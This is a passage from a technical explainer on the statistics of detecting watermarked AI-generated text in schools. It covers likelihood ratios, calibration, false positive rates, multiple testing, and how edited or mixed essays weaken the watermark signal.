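The objection is much stronger against choosing a narrow group. A school could base its rate on everyone who did the same assignment, and refuse to use separate rates for pupils with a different first language or low marks. It can then treat facts about the individual pupil, such as their drafts, as separate evidence.

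Instead of settling on one base rate, the school can also work backwards from the posterior probability it requires. With a likelihood ratio of 80, a posterior probability of 95% requires a base rate of at least 19%. With a ratio of 3,000, it requires only 0.6%. The panel then only has to agree on whether the base rate is above that figure, which is often much easier.

### Why the score is worth more than "positive"

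A bare "positive" at a 1% false positive rate cannot reach a ratio of 3,000, but a score can. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for unmarked texts and 4 for marked ones. The 1% threshold is then 2.33, and about 95% of marked texts score above it, so a "positive" has a ratio of about 95. If the teacher knows the score x, the ratio is the height of the marked curve at x divided by the height of the unmarked curve at x, which simplifies to exp(4x − 8).

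| Score | p-value | Likelihood ratio | Posterior probability at a 2% base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Positive" only | Below 0.01 | 95 | 66% |
| 2.4 | 0.008 | 5 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 55 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 3,000 | 98% |
| 6 | 0.000000001 | 9 million | Over 99.99% |

All four scores are positives, but a pupil with a score of 2.4 probably did not hand in marked text. Marked texts seldom score as low as 2.4, so that score is not much more likely with a watermark than without one.

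The ratio of 95 is correct for someone who knows only that the result was positive. It covers all scores above the threshold, but false positives cluster near the bottom of that range. In this example, 87% of false positives score below 3, compared with 12% of true positives. If a provider withholds the score, the pupils it has wrongly flagged therefore lose the most.

A score can even have a fairly small p-value and still be evidence in the pupil's favour. The two curves cross at a score of 2, where the ratio is exactly 1. A score of 1.7 has a p-value of 0.045, which many researchers would call statistically significant, but it is more than three times as probable for an unmarked text as for a marked one.

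Mistral's detector returns a p-value designed to err on the high side, which is more useful than a bare "positive". Someone who doesn't know how marked texts score can't calculate the ratio from a p-value, but can calculate its upper limit. If marked texts averaged m instead of 4, the ratio at score x would be exp(mx − m²/2), which is largest when m equals x, giving exp(x²/2). A p-value of exactly 0.01 corresponds to a score of 2.33, so the ratio cannot exceed 15 in this model, whatever marked texts average. People who take a p-value of 0.01 to mean odds of 100 to 1 are exaggerating the evidence at least sixfold, even before considering the base rate.

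### Detectors built on likelihood ratios

Some detectors already estimate likelihoods internally. For example, a user who knows what share of texts SynthID-Text's Bayesian score assumes to be watermarked can recover the likelihood ratio by dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds. Suppose the score is 0.95 and the assumed share is 50%. The posterior odds are 19 and the prior odds are 1, so the likelihood ratio is 19. In a class where only 2% of texts are watermarked, the same likelihood ratio gives a posterior probability of 28% instead of 95%.

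A detector can get a larger ratio from the same text by working out where the model had a choice. In the paragraph with 120 green tokens, suppose 100 of the 200 tokens involved an even choice and the other 100 were forced. A forced token is green half the time with or without the watermark, so it isn't evidence either way. A marked paragraph would typically have 70 green tokens among the choices and 50 among the forced ones. The ratio is then 1.4^70 × 0.6^30, or about 3,700, compared with 56 when the detector treats all tokens alike. If the 120 green tokens were split evenly, 60 and 60, the ratio would be 0.8, which is slight evidence against a watermark.

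*A Likelihood Based Approach for Watermark Detection* (Li, Li and Zhang, 2025) presents a detector that combines the key with the probabilities that the model gave to each possible next token. In tests on text from two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, it improved the detection rate for short, unedited texts by about 65% on average over a baseline method. These probabilities depend on the prompt, which a teacher doesn't have, so Li and colleagues also study how to estimate them. They extend the method to texts in which someone has substituted, inserted or deleted words.

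Ma (2026), in *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection*, avoids the need for the probabilities. The method is for the Gumbel-max watermark, a different scheme in which the key completely determines each choice. The key gives every token in the vocabulary a random number between 0 and 1, and the model tends to write tokens with high numbers. The detector looks up the number R of the token that appears in the text. In unmarked text all values of R are equally likely. In marked text the ratio depends on the choice the model had:

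| Choice the model had | Ratio for one token | At R = 0.9 | At R = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One possible token | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two equally likely tokens | 2R | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Four equally likely tokens | 4R³ | 2.9 | 0.03 |

The correct row is unknown, so Ma's method averages over a range of possibilities with weights fixed in advance. If these three rows had equal weight, a token with R = 0.9 would get a ratio of 1.9, and one with R = 0.2 would get 0.48. The simplest version multiplies the tokens' averages to get the ratio for the text. The real method uses much more finely spaced possibilities, and some versions average over the whole text instead of token by token.

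Badly chosen weights can make the detector miss more watermarks, but they cannot increase its false positives, because the ratio averages 1 over unmarked texts whatever the weights. So at most 1% of unmarked texts can ever reach a ratio of 100, even if the examiner checks after every sentence and stops as soon as the ratio looks high. An ordinary p-value does not protect against such repeated checking. The guarantee requires the numbers R to behave randomly in unmarked text, which repeated phrases can prevent. Ma cautions that the guarantee applies to the exact formulas and not strictly to the software version, which approximates some of them.

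In simulations, Ma's detector had a miss rate for marked texts at most 0.8 percentage points higher than the best rule in each comparison. A simpler version, which makes a single assumption about the less likely tokens, had a miss rate up to 9.6 points higher. On real outputs from two open models, Ma's detector separated marked from unmarked text better than the simpler version in all eight comparisons that left room for improvement, but the best existing score generally did better than both. Ma's detector has the advantage of working fairly well when nobody knows what the marked text should look like. Ma does not claim that it resists arbitrary edits.

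OpenAI's detector could probably extract more evidence too. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee study texts in which a fixed share stays watermarked. They prove that as these texts get longer, the miss rate of a detector that simply adds up token scores falls more slowly than the best possible test's. They propose another test that uses the same token scores and achieves the fastest possible decline.

### Calibration

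A ratio from any of these methods is useful only if it is accurate. Statisticians call a method calibrated if results it reports as a ratio of 100 are 100 times as common among marked texts as among unmarked ones, and the same holds for every other value.

A provider can check the detector's likelihood ratios using texts whose origin it knows. Suppose it runs 10,000 watermarked and 10,000 unwatermarked essays through the detector, and 300 of the watermarked ones get a ratio close to 100. If that ratio is accurate, about three of the unwatermarked essays should also get a ratio close to 100. If 12 do, the ratio should have been about 25. The provider can correct this by fitting a curve that converts the detector's scores into the ratios observed in the test, then checking the curve on new essays.

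A detector can separate marked from unmarked texts very well and still be badly calibrated. If every reported ratio were the square of the correct one, the texts would stay in the same order, and the detection rate at a given false positive rate would not change. But a correct ratio of 30 would be reported as 900, and a teacher who trusted it would be far too confident.

Very large ratios are almost impossible to check directly. In the normal-score example, about 2% of marked texts score above 6. If none of 10,000 unmarked test essays scores that high, the true share could still be as high as 0.03%, so the test alone shows only that a score above 6 has a ratio of at least about 76. The rest of the 9 million depends on assuming that the normal curve is accurate far out in its tail. Ordinary mistakes also limit the ratio. If, once in 10,000 tests, the school uploads the wrong pupil's file and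 that file is marked, the ratio for the essay in question can't be much above 10,000, however high the score.

Calibration also depends on the kind of text. OpenAI's psychology figures give a ratio of 80 for a 200-token passage, but that ratio may be wrong for a chemistry report of the same length, because the model had fewer words to choose from. Before using a ratio, a school should ask the provider for a calibration test on essays similar in length, subject and level to its pupils' own.

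## Checking the false positive rate and counting the tests

The false positive rate behind a likelihood ratio usually comes from a formula that assumes the tokens of an unmarked text behave like independent coin tosses. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee make a similar assumption about textGrain's token scores. Human writing can violate these assumptions. To find the real rate, someone has to run the detector on many texts known to have no watermark and count the positives.

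### Repeated phrases

Early studies checked only about 500 unmarked texts each. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) scored 100,000 Wikipedia passages, each 256 tokens long and in several languages overall, with ten different keys. The measured false positive rates were much higher than the rates the formula gave. One passage, about the insect genus Nesothrips, had no watermark but got a p-value of 10⁻²¹, or one in a billion trillion.

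The passage contained a bulleted list, which repeated the same few formatting tokens. A repeated sequence always gets the same colours, so if it happens to be green, the detector counts the same chance result again at every bullet.

Suppose a pupil's reading log has 400 tokens, including a ten-token heading that appears 11 times. With g at one half, a 1% threshold requires about 23 more green tokens than the 200 expected. The heading has a 5% chance of containing at least eight green tokens, in which case its 11 copies alone contribute a surplus of 33 or more. Averaged over all possible colourings, the detector flags about 11% of such logs instead of the 1% given by the formula. Tightening the threshold to 0.1% lowers the actual rate only to about 6%.

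Fernandez and colleagues replaced the normal curve with exact probabilities, which narrowed the gap. They also scored each sequence (a token and the preceding tokens that determine its colour) only the first time it appeared. With both changes, the measured rates matched the theoretical ones, except in a version of the watermark that ignores the preceding tokens, where they were still slightly too high. In the reading log, the detector would score 300 tokens instead of 400 and lose almost no evidence, because the repeats add nothing new.

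Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) uses a permutation test instead of the formula. The detector scores the text with the real key and with many random substitute keys, and the p-value is roughly the share of substitutes that score at least as high as the real key. A repeated phrase can also inflate the substitutes' scores, so it doesn't favor the real key. The online demonstration used only 100 permutations, which is too few to produce a p-value much below 1%.

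Splitting text into tokens can create repeats that a reader would not notice. "Nesothrips" became "Nes", "oth" and "rips", and "rips" occurred again in "thrips". Each model splits words differently, so a false positive rate measured for one may not hold for another. *Topic-Based Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) tested a watermark on 1,000 human texts and found a false positive rate of 0.2% with one model's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and 0.7% with another's of about 50,000. Those rates amount to two texts and seven, so the difference could easily be chance. Even so, a provider should repeat its check whenever it changes how its model splits words.

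### Phrases that one key favours

Averaging over ten keys, as the 2023 study did, can hide a bad one. Any particular key makes some common human phrases green and others red, and a provider that keeps using that key will favour the same phrases every time. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, give the example of a key that raises the expected green share of unmarked text from 50% to 50.5%. In the green-list formula, this has the following effect:

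| Length in tokens | Actual rate if the formula promises 1% | Actual rate if it promises 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1.4% | 0.16% |
| 800 | 2.0% | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 80% | 53% |

The false positive rate roughly doubles for a school essay and could be dozens or hundreds of times too high for a doctoral thesis. A longer text gives stronger evidence only if the key has no such bias.

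The 2025 study tried 50 candidate keys for each combination of watermark and tokeniser (the software that splits text into tokens). It ran each key on 100 unmarked texts and kept the one whose p-values were most evenly spread between 0 and 1, as they should be without a watermark. A sample of 100 texts is enough to reject a very bad key, but not to do much more. The keys' average p-values had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04, and chance alone would produce about 0.03. The study's second check was more useful. It compared the chosen keys' theoretical and measured false positive rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents of up to 100,000 tokens.

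Quotations and boilerplate can cause the same problem in a single class. Suppose every pupil answers a question in 200 tokens and quotes the same 60-token passage, in which 40 tokens happen to be green. The 1% threshold requires a surplus of 17 green tokens, and the quotation supplies ten of them. About 14% of honest pupils will test positive. Scoring repeated text only once doesn't help, because the passage appears only once in each essay. The school should remove quotations, the printed question and any template text from every essay before testing. If it waits until it has seen the scores, it may be tempted to choose the version that gives the result it wants.

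### How many clean texts a claim needs

A detector that flags none of n unmarked texts may still have a false positive rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of no false positives is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A provider that claims a false positive rate of one in 100,000 therefore needs to test about 300,000 clean texts and find no false positives. The same result on 3,000 texts supports only a claim of one in 1,000. Pangram flagged none of the 1,226 old forum posts in Ruby's test, so its false positive rate on such posts could still be as high as 0.24%. One false positive in n texts raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the provider would need about 470,000 texts to support its claim of one in 100,000.

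The texts must also be reasonably independent. A thousand excerpts from one novel give much weaker evidence than a thousand essays by different pupils. The million results in the 2023 study came from 100,000 passages, each scored ten times, so the study's claim to control rates below one in a million depends mostly on the mathematics. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's watermark of that name on a million separate Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens. The measured rate stayed close to the theoretical one down to about one in 10,000, a rate at which a million passages should still produce 100 false positives.

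Some developers instead set the threshold from a sample, at the score that only 1% of clean texts exceed. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) did this with about 1,000 texts from each source, and reports that the false positive rate on new texts varied around the target. With 1,000 texts, the threshold depends on only the ten highest-scoring ones, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.7%. At 1.7%, a likelihood ratio calculated as 80 would really be 47.

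A school with access to a detector may be able to check its false positive rate. Work that pupils handed in before 2 August 2026 can't carry Claude's watermark, even if Claude wrote it. If the school ran 3,000 of these essays through Anthropic's detector with the names removed, and it flagged none, the school could be fairly confident that the rate for its pupils was below 0.1%.

### Rates for different kinds of text

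A detector with a low overall false positive rate can still have a high rate for a particular kind of writing. Suppose a detector flags 100 of 100,000 clean texts, or 0.1%. If 2,000 of the texts are lab reports and 40 of those are flagged, the rate for lab reports is 2%. A chemistry teacher who used the overall rate would overstate the likelihood ratio for a flagged lab report twentyfold.

Providers should therefore measure the rate separately by length, language, genre and group of writers. A study for the European Commission (2026) includes consistent performance across purposes and domains in its definition of a marking technique's reliability. The rule of three applies to each combination of these factors. Four languages, three lengths and three genres make 36 combinations, so supporting a rate of 0.1% in every one takes at least 108,000 clean texts. A few combinations may show a high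 rate by chance, so the provider should retest those on new texts before drawing conclusions.

The clean texts must also be written by humans. *WoE Wrote It?* found that false positive rates were lowest on unmarked output from the model under test, averaging 0% and 0.3% for two models against a 1% target. A provider that tests only on its own model's unmarked output could therefore understate the false positive rate for human writing.

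In an independent audit, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared four style detectors on texts that varied in topic, length and the AI model used. They propose that an institution first choose the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, then compare how much AI text each detector finds within that limit. At a limit of 0.5%, only Pangram still detected AI text accurately. Pangram's result doesn't apply to watermark detectors, but the same procedure would work for them if providers gave auditors access.

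### Classes that allow some AI use

So far a false positive has meant a positive result on text without a watermark. A school that allows some AI use also has to avoid accusing pupils whose essays contain a watermark for a permitted reason. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated this problem in *Watermark in the Classroom*. The p-value was below 0.05 for 4% of the essays that people wrote alone, close to the expected 5%, and for 25.5% of the essays in which a model had corrected only spelling and grammar. If a school permits such corrections, a teacher who treated a p-value below 0.05 as proof of cheating would wrongly accuse about a quarter of the pupils who used only that help.

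The study used 8,884 essays by non-native English speakers on eight questions, and 385 by native speakers on 273 topics. Two small open models edited the essays, adding either a green-list or a Gumbel-max watermark, under seven instructions ranging from correcting grammar to expanding the essay.

Xie and colleagues solve this problem with conformal prediction, which compares a new essay with past essays that followed the rule. If k of n past essays have a p-value at least as low as the new one's, the new essay's conformal p-value is (1 + k) / (n + 1). Suppose a teacher has 200 past essays with permitted grammar corrections, and six have p-values at least as low as the new essay's. The conformal p-value is 7/201, or 3.5%, so a teacher using a 5% limit would flag the essay. The calculation works for any distribution of watermark scores, as long as a new essay that follows the rule is comparable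 to the past ones.

The study tested versions of the method for three classroom situations, each with a 5% target:

| Situation | Past essays used for comparison | Rule-abiding essays flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large class, same question as in earlier years | 30, 50 or 200 on that question | About 5% or less on average |
| Small classes, varied assignments | 30, 50 or 200, with equal weight for each assignment | About 5% or less on average |
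| Non-native speakers in a mostly native class | 385 by native speakers and 5, 15 or 30 by non-native speakers | 3.0% to 8.4% with the better weighting, 4.7% to 13.2% with none |

The last situation is the hardest because models correct more of a non-native speaker's words, which leaves a stronger watermark even when the pupil obeys the rule. BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool* reports that OpenAI had warned of a related danger, that watermarking could stigmatise AI as a writing tool for non-native speakers. When the rule allowed only grammar correction and the teacher had 15 past essays by non-native speakers, comparison with the whole pool wrongly flagged 12.7% of non-native speakers. Giving more weight to past essays with scores similar to theirs reduced this to about 8%, still well above the target. Using only the 15 essays would flag nobody, because the lowest possible conformal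 p-value would be 1/16, or 6.25%, which is also above the target.

A school can reasonably use separate comparisons here for pupils with different first languages, even if it refuses to use separate base rates for them. Separate comparisons protect non-native speakers from a threshold that fits only native speakers.

When only grammar correction was allowed, the method caught nearly every pupil who had a model expand the essay, even with only 30 past essays for comparison. It usually missed smaller breaches. When pupils had the model fix awkward sentences as well as grammar, the method detected fewer than half of the substantially edited essays with 30 past essays, and the detection rate stayed low with more past essays.

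These results are promising, but a 5% limit still flags one honest pupil in 20. To use a limit of 0.1%, a teacher would need at least 999 past essays that followed the rule. The simulation also edited each finished essay once, whereas real pupils may go back to a model many times. It used the same model for the past and new essays, which a teacher can rarely arrange. The method also requires a p-value or score, so it can't be used with OpenAI's detector, which reports only whether it found a watermark.

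### Counting the tests

A false positive rate applies to each test, and schools run many tests. At a rate of 1%, 10,000 honest essays produce about 100 false positives. A pupil who hands in 40 honest essays has a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of at least one false positive. A school that treated a second positive as proof of misuse would wrongly judge about 6% of such pupils guilty.

These figures assume that a pupil's results are independent. If the key favours a pupil's usual phrases, that pupil may get false positives repeatedly while most others get none. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios therefore overstates the strength of a second positive for the same pupil.

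If ten independent detectors each have a 1% false positive rate, the chance that at least one flags an unmarked text is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. A teacher who doesn't know which model a pupil might have used could easily run ten detectors, and a shared detector that checks every provider's key might run that many tests automatically.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall error rate by the number of tests. To keep the total at 1% over ten detectors, each must use a rate of 0.1%. Equivalently, the teacher can multiply the smallest p-value by the number of tests, as TextSeal's detector does with the three tests it runs on each text. For a whole school to keep the chance of any false positive among 10,000 essays at 1%, the rate for each essay would have to be one in a million. By the rule of three, the provider would need three million clean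 texts to support that rate.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the average share of false positives among the flagged essays instead of trying to prevent every one. Suppose a school tests 500 essays and will accept a share of 5%. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the first with 0.0001 (5% divided by 500), the second with 0.0002, the third with 0.0003, and so on. It then finds the last p-value that is within its limit and flags the essay with that p-value and all those before it.

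| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | No |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.0005 | No |

If all the other p-values are above 0.01, an ordinary 1% threshold would flag only these five essays, about as many as it would flag by chance among 500 honest pupils. Bonferroni with a 5% overall limit would flag only two. The procedure is better for choosing which essays to look into than for deciding a case, because it controls an average over the flagged group, and the weakest result in that group may be much less reliable than the rest.

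A panel that combines one essay's likelihood ratio with a base rate doesn't need to correct for the other pupils' essays, because the base rate already accounts for how many of them are honest. The panel still has to count every test of that one essay. If a teacher tests the whole essay, then the conclusion, then a version without quotations, and reports only the highest score, the likelihood ratio for that score will be too high.

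### Many keys

A detector can also run many tests on one text. Some proposed watermarks give each user a separate key, so that the mark identifies the user as well as the model. To decide whether a text is marked, the detector tries every key and takes the highest score. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (Fu and Russell, 2025) shows that false positives increase with the number of users. With 1,000 independent keys and a false positive rate of 0.1% for each, 63% of unmarked texts would match at least one user. With a million keys, an overall rate of 1% requires a rate of one in 100 million per key. In the green-list scheme, this raises the z-score threshold from 2.33 for a single key to 5.6.

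Fu and Russell propose using some tokens for a common watermark and the rest for a watermark specific to the user. The detector tests for the common watermark once to decide whether the text is marked, and uses the other tokens to identify the user. In their experiments, this greatly reduced false positives and kept detection accurate. However, splitting the tokens leaves fewer for each watermark, which matters most in short texts.

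Anthropic's watermark contains no information about the user, but the same arithmetic applies to any provider that changes its key regularly. If a provider used a new key every month and tested an undated essay against a year's keys, each with a 1% false positive rate, the overall false positive rate would be 11%. TextSeal also uses two keys, but its detector combines their scores before calculating a p-value, so they count as one test.

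### What providers have published and what to ask for

OpenAI has published detection rates at a target false positive rate of 1%, but the figures reported so far don't include a false positive rate measured on human writing. Rijo reports that the company plans to release textGrain as open source and add details to its technical report. OpenAI cites "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" as its reason for keeping the detector off the public web.

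According to Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, Anthropic has explained its method in general terms but has not disclosed its settings. Its detector appears to have no public false positive rate. Anthropic promises more detailed technical guidance.

Google has published the SynthID-Text method, code and test results. Sander and colleagues object that its Bayesian detector doesn't control the false positive rate and that its results don't carry over well from one kind of text to another, so they used a simpler z-test instead. Of the four companies, Meta has published the fullest check of false positive rates, though it used Wikipedia passages, not school essays.

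Before relying on a detector, a school should ask its provider for:

- the measured false positive rate on human writing, with the number of texts, the number of false positives and the source of the texts
- the same figures by length, language and genre, including essays by pupils of a similar age and by non-native speakers
- confirmation that the tests used the current key, tokeniser and threshold
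- an explanation of how the detector treats repeated phrases, quotations and boilerplate
- the number of keys and tests behind each result, and whether the reported p-value allows for them
- the score or p-value for every text, and permission to test the school's own clean essays

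## Edited and mixed texts

A pupil who uses a model may change some of its words, add their own paragraphs, or paste one of its passages into an essay they otherwise wrote alone. Each of these lowers the detector score by an amount that depends on how many changes there are and where they are.

### How unmarked words dilute the score

Suppose a pupil pastes 200 tokens from a watermarked model into an essay. In the green-list scheme with g = 0.5, 130 of those tokens are green, 30 more than expected by chance. Scored without the rest of the essay, the passage gets 30 / √50 = 4.24, and only about one unwatermarked passage in 90,000 would score as high.

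The whole essay is 2,000 tokens long, and the pupil wrote the other 1,800. These add no surplus of green tokens on average, but they do add random variation. The expected surplus is still 30, while the standard deviation has grown from about 7 to about 22. The essay's expected score is therefore only 1.34, and 9% of unmarked essays would score at least that high. In general, for a marked passage of m tokens in a text of T tokens,

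expected score of the text = score of the passage × √(m/T)

A longer text can make up for dilution, but slowly. If the marked share of a text halves, the text must be four times as long to get the same score. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2024), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, give a formula for the length at which the expected score reaches the threshold. With 60% green tokens in the marked parts and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it gives:

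| Marked share of the text | Tokens needed for an even chance of detection | Words, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 240 | 180 |
| 50% | 950 | 720 |
| 25% | 3,800 | 2,900 |
| 10% | 24,000 | 18,000 |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tested 600-token passages containing 150 tokens from a marked model. They report an AUC above 0.95, which means a randomly chosen mixed passage outscored a randomly chosen human one more than 95% of the time. Even so, if both sets of scores follow normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a detection rate of only 50% at a false positive rate of 1%, and 22% at 0.1%. *ByteMark* (2026) makes the same point about edited text. Four of the five watermarks tested still had an AUC above 0.95 after random deletion of 15% of the words or insertion of 15% extra tokens, but this doesn't guarantee a high detection rate at a threshold set on clean text.

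### Why scattered edits cost more than their share

If a token's colour depends on the four preceding tokens, changing one token disturbs its own score and the next four. A token keeps its signal only if it and the four tokens before it are all unchanged. When a pupil changes 25% of the tokens at random, the chance of that is 0.75⁵, or 24%, so the text keeps less than a quarter of its signal even though three quarters of the model's tokens remain.

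The four-token setting is an illustration, and providers may use different settings. Meta's watermark uses three preceding tokens, both in TextSeal and in the version that *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes. Using fewer preceding tokens makes the watermark more robust to editing but also makes its pattern easier for outsiders to work out.

| Preceding tokens used | Signal left after changing 5% | After 10% | After 25% |
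| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 81% | 56% |
| 3 | 81% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 77% | 59% | 24% |

OpenAI's editing tests of textGrain imply broadly similar losses.

Light editing can cause a detector to miss a watermark even if, as Anthropic expects, it "probably won't remove the watermark completely". If each token's mark depends on the four tokens before it, changing 10% of the words lowers the expected score of a fully marked 800-token essay from 5.66 to 3.34. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detection rate drops from over 99% to about 60%. For a 200-token passage, it drops from 39% to about 8%.

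The position of the edits can matter more than their number. If a pupil rewrites one block of 200 tokens in the 800-token essay, only that block and the four tokens after it lose their signal, and the detection rate is still about 87%. If the pupil instead changes 200 tokens scattered at random, the detection rate is about 4%.

Swapping a word for an obvious synonym can push the score below that of human text. When the model has an even choice between "overcast" and "grey", the word it writes is green 70% of the time. The other word is green only 30% of the time, because when the colours differ, the model has usually taken the green one. A pupil who swaps them therefore inserts a word that is less likely to be green than an ordinary human word, which is green 50% of the time. Ye (2026) proves in *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* that the same thing happens with the Gumbel-max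 watermark when the preceding words are unchanged. If every edit were a swap like this, changing 25% of the tokens would leave about 16% of the signal instead of 24%.

Li, Ruan and colleagues measured how much edits weaken the standard Gumbel-max detector, which adds up the token scores, in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024). A small open model, OPT-1.3B, continued 1,000 prompts for 400 tokens each. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector identified 87.8% of the unedited texts. It identified 64.7% after the researchers replaced a random 5% of the tokens with dictionary synonyms, and 30.2% when they instead replaced the 5% of tokens that carried the strongest watermark signal.

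A pupil can't do the last of these on purpose, because identifying those tokens requires the key, so 30.2% is close to a worst case. The model also ran at a low temperature, which left few real choices of token. The researchers found that edits did less damage at higher temperatures.

### A test designed for edited text

Adding up token scores works less well after editing, because every replaced word adds noise to the total. Li and colleagues propose a truncated goodness-of-fit test, which compares the distribution of the scores with the distribution expected in unmarked text.

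The test converts each token's score into a p-value. In unmarked text these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 40 of 400 tokens should have one below 0.1. If 64 do, that is four standard deviations above the expected count, even if the other 336 tokens look ordinary. The test tries many cut-offs besides 0.1 and uses the one where the excess is least likely to be chance. It is called "truncated" because it leaves out the very smallest p-values, since one or two tokens that scored high by chance could otherwise decide the result.

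Trying many cut-offs makes it more likely that one will show a surprising excess by chance, so the researchers set the threshold by simulating unmarked text. On 5,000 human-written texts, the false positive rate stayed between 0.6% and 1.4%, against a target of 1%.

The new test can be used without knowing how much of the text someone has edited. Its advantage over the standard detector was largest when the model had few plausible choices for each token. At a very low temperature, it missed about 30% of unedited 400-token texts, while the standard detector missed about 60%. Elsewhere the gain was small. On 100 poems, both methods detected the watermark until random edits had changed roughly 40% of the tokens, and the new test's limit was at most 1.5 percentage points higher.

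No test can reliably tell a very long edited text from a human one if the surviving marked tokens are scattered at random and their number grows more slowly than the square root of the text's length. When more marked tokens survive, the new test can succeed where a sum fails. Suppose that in a text of n tokens a share n⁻ᵖ keeps the watermark, and that the model's most likely next word has a probability of 1 − n⁻ᑫ. As n grows, the new test's errors vanish if q + 2p is below 1, while a sum's errors vanish only if q + p is below one half. With p and q both 0.3, only the new test works.

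Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show that no test can detect textGrain in its default configuration unless q + p is below one half. OpenAI's simple sum therefore detects the mark wherever any test can, but heavy editing hides textGrain sooner than it hides a Gumbel-max watermark.

### Searching for a marked passage

A pasted passage leaves its signal in one place, so a detector can test parts of the essay separately to keep the surrounding text from diluting that signal. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed WinMax, which calculates a z-score for every continuous stretch of text and reports the highest score.

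When a detector scores many stretches of a text, the highest score is often large by chance. TextSeal's detector limits the search to windows of 50, 100, 200 tokens and so on, each starting half a window after the previous one. A 2,000-token essay has about 160 such windows, compared with two million possible stretches. Even so, at a 1% false positive rate per window, an essay with no watermark would produce 1.6 false positives on average.

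Sander and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of windows, and another for the detector's three tests (the whole text, the best window and combinations of windows). For the pasted passage in the green-list example, the corrected p-value is 0.000011 × 160 × 3, or about 0.005. This is much stronger evidence than the whole essay's p-value of 0.09, but it depends on a window lining up with the passage. In the worst case, the best 200-token window contains only 150 of the pasted tokens, which gives an expected score of 3.2 and a corrected p-value of about 0.35.

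To test the search, Sander and colleagues put 400 marked tokens into Wikipedia text of various lengths. The whole-text test did not reach a p-value of 0.01 in documents longer than about 4,000 tokens. The search still gave a p-value below 0.0001 at 12,000 tokens, when only 3.3% of the document was marked.

The researchers then split the 400 tokens into equal fragments within an 8,000-token document. The search succeeded with up to three fragments but failed with five, each about 80 tokens long. An 8,000-token document has about 640 windows, and there are roughly 880 billion ways to choose five of them, so the correction for multiple comparisons is very large. These results are probably better than a school would get, because the researchers chose generation settings that strengthened the watermark and didn't edit the marked passages.

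A provider can instead set the threshold from a sample of unmarked essays, using the highest window score in each. This can be less strict than multiplying p-values, because overlapping windows often produce the same false alarm. *ByteMark* recommends recalibrating the threshold this way for WinMax.

Other methods look for the boundaries of marked passages. *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2025) builds on binary segmentation, which finds the point where the scores change most, splits the text there and repeats the search in each part. Binary segmentation can go wrong when a text has several boundaries, so the method compares many shorter segments and favours the narrowest one with a clear change. *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025) looks for the start and end of each marked passage together. For books and large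 collections, where speed matters, *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts* (2024) offers a search whose running time grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, while WinMax's grows with the square of the length.

A teacher should be careful with a report that highlights individual sentences. Once TextSeal's detector detects the watermark in a document, it drops the corrections and uses a simple moving average to choose which words to highlight. The false positive rate applies to the document, not to each highlighted sentence.

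### What an intermediate score supports

Suppose an 800-token essay scores 2.83, half the expected score of a fully marked one. At least four histories predict that score:

- A marked model wrote the essay, and the pupil changed 13% of the words here and there.
- The pupil wrote the essay, and the model rewrote half of the sentences.
- The pupil wrote half of the essay and pasted in the other half.
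- The model wrote all of it, on a subject that left it half the usual choice of words.

The score is about 55 times as probable under any of these as it would be if the essay had no watermark. But it is equally probable under all four, so it gives the teacher no reason to prefer one of them.

The provider's own software can also weaken the mark before anyone edits the text. Speculative decoding speeds up writing by having a small model draft several tokens at a time and a large model replace those it rejects. Depending on how the provider combines this with the watermark, the replacement tokens may lose the mark or carry it under a different key. Sander and colleagues found that one such set-up reduced the detection rate for SynthID-Text on 200-token answers from 89% to 50%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An intermediate score is therefore not proof that a person edited the text.

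The location of the signal can help show how the pupil used the model. Scores of 4 on one half of the essay and 0 on the other are about 55 times as probable if the pupil pasted in the high-scoring half as if the signal was spread evenly. The ratio drops to about 27 if the teacher didn't know beforehand which half to expect. But the pupil may instead have had the model polish only the high-scoring half, or may have taken the whole essay from the model and then rewritten the low-scoring half. Uneven editing is plausible because *Signature filtering* (2026) found that the surviving signal was often more concentrated after edits.

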